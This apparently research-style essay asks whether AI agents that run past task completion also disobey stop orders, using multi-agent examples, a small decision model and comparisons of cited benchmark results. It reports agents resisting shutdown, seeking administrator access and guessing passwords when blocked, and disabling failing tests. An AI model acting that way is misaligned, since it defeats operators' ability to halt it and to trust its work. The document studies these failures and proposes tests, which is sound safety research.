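The two failures can be linked in a team even if every model in it is obedient. A team has finished when every agent is idle and no message is in transit, and the same condition must hold before an operator can say it has halted, so a team that can't confirm it has finished can't confirm a halt either.

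Suppose the reviewer asks the coder for a fix, and just afterward the shop owner tells the planner to stop. The planner stops at once. The coder, which has not received the order, edits the report and sends the new version to the reviewer. If the reviewer then reports to the planner, its message restarts the planner, the only agent that had obeyed the order.

Perez's warning about stopping an agent system at only one point is the closest published argument to this. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* quotes an AutoGen user who ran into the problem and complained that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". A program with this fault would keep running after its agents had finished, and also after one of them had obeyed an order to stop.

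*Human Control* (2023), a review of definitions and algorithms, notes that on Soares and colleagues' account, a corrigible agent should create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Utility indifference, an early proposal, aims to make an agent indifferent to whether someone shuts it down, but this gives the agent no reason to avoid creating subagents that ignore a shutdown. An orchestrator could therefore stop on command and leave behind a subagent that ignores the same command.

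The argument from structure concerns the team's message routes and harness, so it can't predict how a model will respond to a stop order that reaches it. It is weak for teams whose members take turns under one harness, because the harness can check for a stop between replies. It is stronger when agents work for different people or organisations and keep their records private, the arrangement that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* studies. In such teams, one owner may have no authority over the other agents and no way to see whether they have stopped.

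### Why a late stop may predict nothing

There is a good case that failures to finish don't predict failures to obey a stop, though this view has no obvious advocate in the literature. An agent that misjudges whether its work is complete has a false belief about the work, whereas obeying an order depends on how much weight the agent gives to the person who gives it. A coding agent that keeps rerunning a passing test may only lack a reason to stop, and may halt at once when ordered to.

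A small model makes the disagreement precise. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the work being unfinished, *V* the value it places on finishing, *c* the cost of another step and *w* the weight it gives to an order to stop. Without an order, it continues if

*pV* > *c*

and after an order it continues only if

*pV* > *c* + *w*

The table shows three imaginary agents, with *c* = 1 and *w* = 20.

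| Agent | State of the work | *p* | *V* | *pV* | Without an order | After an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | finished | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | runs late | stops |
| Certain | finished | 0 | 50 | 0 | stops on time | stops |
| Certain | half done | 1 | 50 | 50 | continues, correctly | ignores it |
| Driven | finished | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | runs late | ignores it |

The confused agent stops late but obeys an order to stop. The certain agent always stops on time when left alone but ignores an order that arrives before it is done, so a developer who looked only for late stops would think it safe. Only the driven agent both stops late and disobeys, as the common cause predicts. Late stops will therefore predict disobedience if real models differ mainly in *V*, but not if they differ mainly in *p*. Language models don't literally compute such sums, but experiments can show which quantity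 varies.

Obedience can even make an agent stop late. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested coding agents with users who kept asking for improvements to the code. The agents sometimes said that no further edits were needed and then edited the code in the same turn. On a set of Java homework problems, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a statement, more than twice the rate of any other model. It recognised that the work was finished but deferred to the user. An agent this compliant might also stop as soon as the user told it to.

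Nor does quitting easily make an agent safe, because an agent that stops at the first suggestion may also stop for an attacker.

However, a false belief can also cause an agent to disobey a stop command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses agents that are uncertain about what people want and treat orders as evidence about it. This should make them defer, since a shutdown command implies that they have misunderstood. But the paper shows that if the programmers make an error in the agent's model of people's preferences, such as a reversed sign, the agent may ignore the command. The agents that dismissed a genuine stop request as suspicious also disobeyed because of a false belief, though a simpler one.

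### What an order would do to each kind of late run

The effect of a stop order would depend on which of the known causes is making the agents stop late. The predictions below are inferred from the mechanism behind each cause, and nobody has tested them side by side. "Works" means that the agents' loops end, though a tool already running may still finish.

| Why the run continues | Stop sent as a message | Stop enforced by the harness |
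|---|---|---|
| The agent never received the stopping rule | Probably works, because it supplies the missing rule | Works |
| Compaction removed the rule | Works until compaction removes the order too | Works if the harness stores the stop outside the record |
| The rule is vague, so the agent keeps checking | May lead to one last check | Works, but may leave an edit half done |
| The agent left endless background scripts | Ends the agent's turn, not the scripts | Works on the agent; someone must kill the scripts |
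| Every reply invites another | Stops one agent until the other writes again | Works if it stops both and discards waiting messages |
| Two agents hand a task back and forth | Fails if the next handoff leaves the order out | Works if it also cancels pending handoffs |
| The output keeps failing a check | The reply "I have stopped" may fail the check too, so the harness calls the agent again | Works only if the retry loop checks for a stop |
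| The planner keeps giving the coder new assignments | The coder stops, then receives another assignment | Works only if it ends the planner's loop too |
| The harness answers each attempt to stop with "keep going" | The agent may obey, then start again | Works if it also turns the reminder off |
| The agent has evidence that it should stop but continues | Most likely to fail | Works |

In most rows, a stop order can fail even when the agent that reads it is willing to stop, because the order reaches the wrong agent or the harness restarts the agent. Willingness is the main issue only when the model is prone to extra checks or already continues despite its own evidence that it should stop. A late-stop rate that mixes these causes is therefore a poor guide to a model's obedience.

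The harness column suggests that late runs are more useful for finding where to test an enforced stop. An enforced stop fails where a hard limit fails, because neither covers the loop. In the NVIDIA example that Hou and colleagues found, a retry loop sits inside a single step of a LangGraph graph, so a harness that looks for a stop request only between steps would have to wait until the model gave a usable answer. The places where a scanner finds no limit are therefore good places to check whether a stop can take effect. But having a limit doesn't guarantee that a stop will work, since LangGraph has a recursion limit and Khan still found actions taking effect after a cancellation.

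### Agents that continue against their own evidence

If late stops were only errors of belief, agents should stop once they had the relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this by breaking the environment in repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder that it had no permission to change. By its fifth step, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had tried to edit the folder and been refused, found that the administrator owned it, and failed to change the permissions. It kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it reached the 80-step limit.

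In 98.6% of such runs across eight models, agents gathered enough evidence to see that they needed outside help, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs reached the step limit. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had this evidence.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found a similar gap in data analysis. They gave thirteen models industrial problems in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. At matching points in the work, agents made the right choice in 92% of cases where they should have continued and in only 19% where they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the trace showed that the agent got a correct result ruling out the next analysis, then ran that analysis anyway.

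The 19% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the scoring counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent left it out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or changed course, which is still a high rate.

These agents had not finished their tasks, so their failures are not strictly late stops. But the failures weaken the claim that agents overrun only because of what they believe. Something other than a lack of information kept these agents going, as it did when they acknowledged a halt but still finished the server check.

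Giving agents permission to stop made a large difference in both studies, though not for every model. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it for persistent faults, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice in 79% of the cases that called for stopping or changing course, up from 23%, but its accuracy in cases where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% with or without the instruction.

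When Biyani and colleagues also gave agents an accepted way to stop and a way to check the stop request, most failures disappeared. A reasonable interpretation is that many agents treat completing the task as the only acceptable ending unless told otherwise. If so, failures to finish and failures to obey a stop would share a cause, but a milder one than a settled tendency to resist, and developers could reduce it with instructions.

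### The same models in different studies

Four models appear both in the tests by Biyani and colleagues and in at least one of these studies, which allows a crude comparison. The columns on outside stops show the share of plain-text stop requests that each model failed to obey.

| Model | Blocked tasks run to the step limit | Right choice when it should stop or change course | Failed to stop, SWE-bench | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench |
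|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 21% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 40% | not tested | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 17% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 23% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The Gemini figure is a minimum because its rate fell by 40 percentage points when Chen and colleagues added the handoff tool.

Gemini kept running far past the point where it should have asked for help, while GPT-5.6 Sol always ended its blocked runs on its own. Gemini also obeyed plain stop requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, as expected if the two failures share a cause. But the two models were almost equal on Terminal-Bench, and Gemini obeyed more than 93% of requests on both benchmarks. A model can therefore persist too long with its own task and still usually stop when told to.

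Gemini was also much easier than Sol to stop with a planted request, even though Sol gave up more easily. This is the opposite of what we would expect if giving up easily made a model obey false stops.

The other three rows show little connection. Kimi, DeepSeek and Sol were about equally bad at stopping on their own evidence, but the rate at which they failed to obey a stop on SWE-bench ranged from 0.3% to 16.0%. DeepSeek made the most correct choices of the three in the data analysis but was the most likely to ignore a stop on SWE-bench.

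The table covers only four models and has gaps, so it can't settle the question. The studies also used different tasks, harnesses and measures, which could hide a real link. But the differences between models are evidence against any cause that would make all agents disobey in the same way.

### A test that measures both

No published study appears to measure both late stopping and obedience to an outside stop order in the same agents on the same tasks. Such a study would need tasks that a program can check for completion, such as the date filter with a fixed set of tests. Researchers would first run each model without interruption and measure how often, and for how long, it continued after the tests passed. They would then replay the same runs, as Biyani and colleagues did with recorded work, and insert an order to stop when the task was half done, one step from the end, or already complete.

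The last of these positions needs a correction, because many agents would have stopped there anyway. If *S*₀ is the share that stop at that point without an order and *S*₁ the share that stop with one, the effect of the order on agents that would otherwise have continued is about

*E* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

If 60% of agents stop without an order and 84% stop with one, the order halted 24 of the 40 in every 100 that would have carried on, which is 60%, not 84%.

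Comparing models alone would take many of them. With seven models, a correlation between late stops and disobedience has to reach about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% test, and with 20 models about 0.44. It would be more informative to change one thing at a time within each model:

- **The amount of unfinished work.** If it is a common cause, compliance should fall as more work remains, and most sharply in the models that run late.
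- **The clarity of the completion rule.** If late stops come from false beliefs, a clearer rule should reduce them without changing obedience.
- **The pressure to finish.** The "keep going" messages that Lee and colleagues used should increase both failures if they have the same source.

The test also needs orders that agents sometimes ignore. When orders carried a verifiable signature, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests, so the expected number of failures in 300 trials is about one at most. Plain-text orders would give more variation, but the study would partly measure how agents judge the sender. Using both kinds of order would separate suspicion of the sender from reluctance to leave work unfinished.

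The researchers should also repeat the test with teams, sending the stop order to one agent and recording when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. If a model stops when it works alone but its team keeps going, the failure comes from how the team passes on the order.
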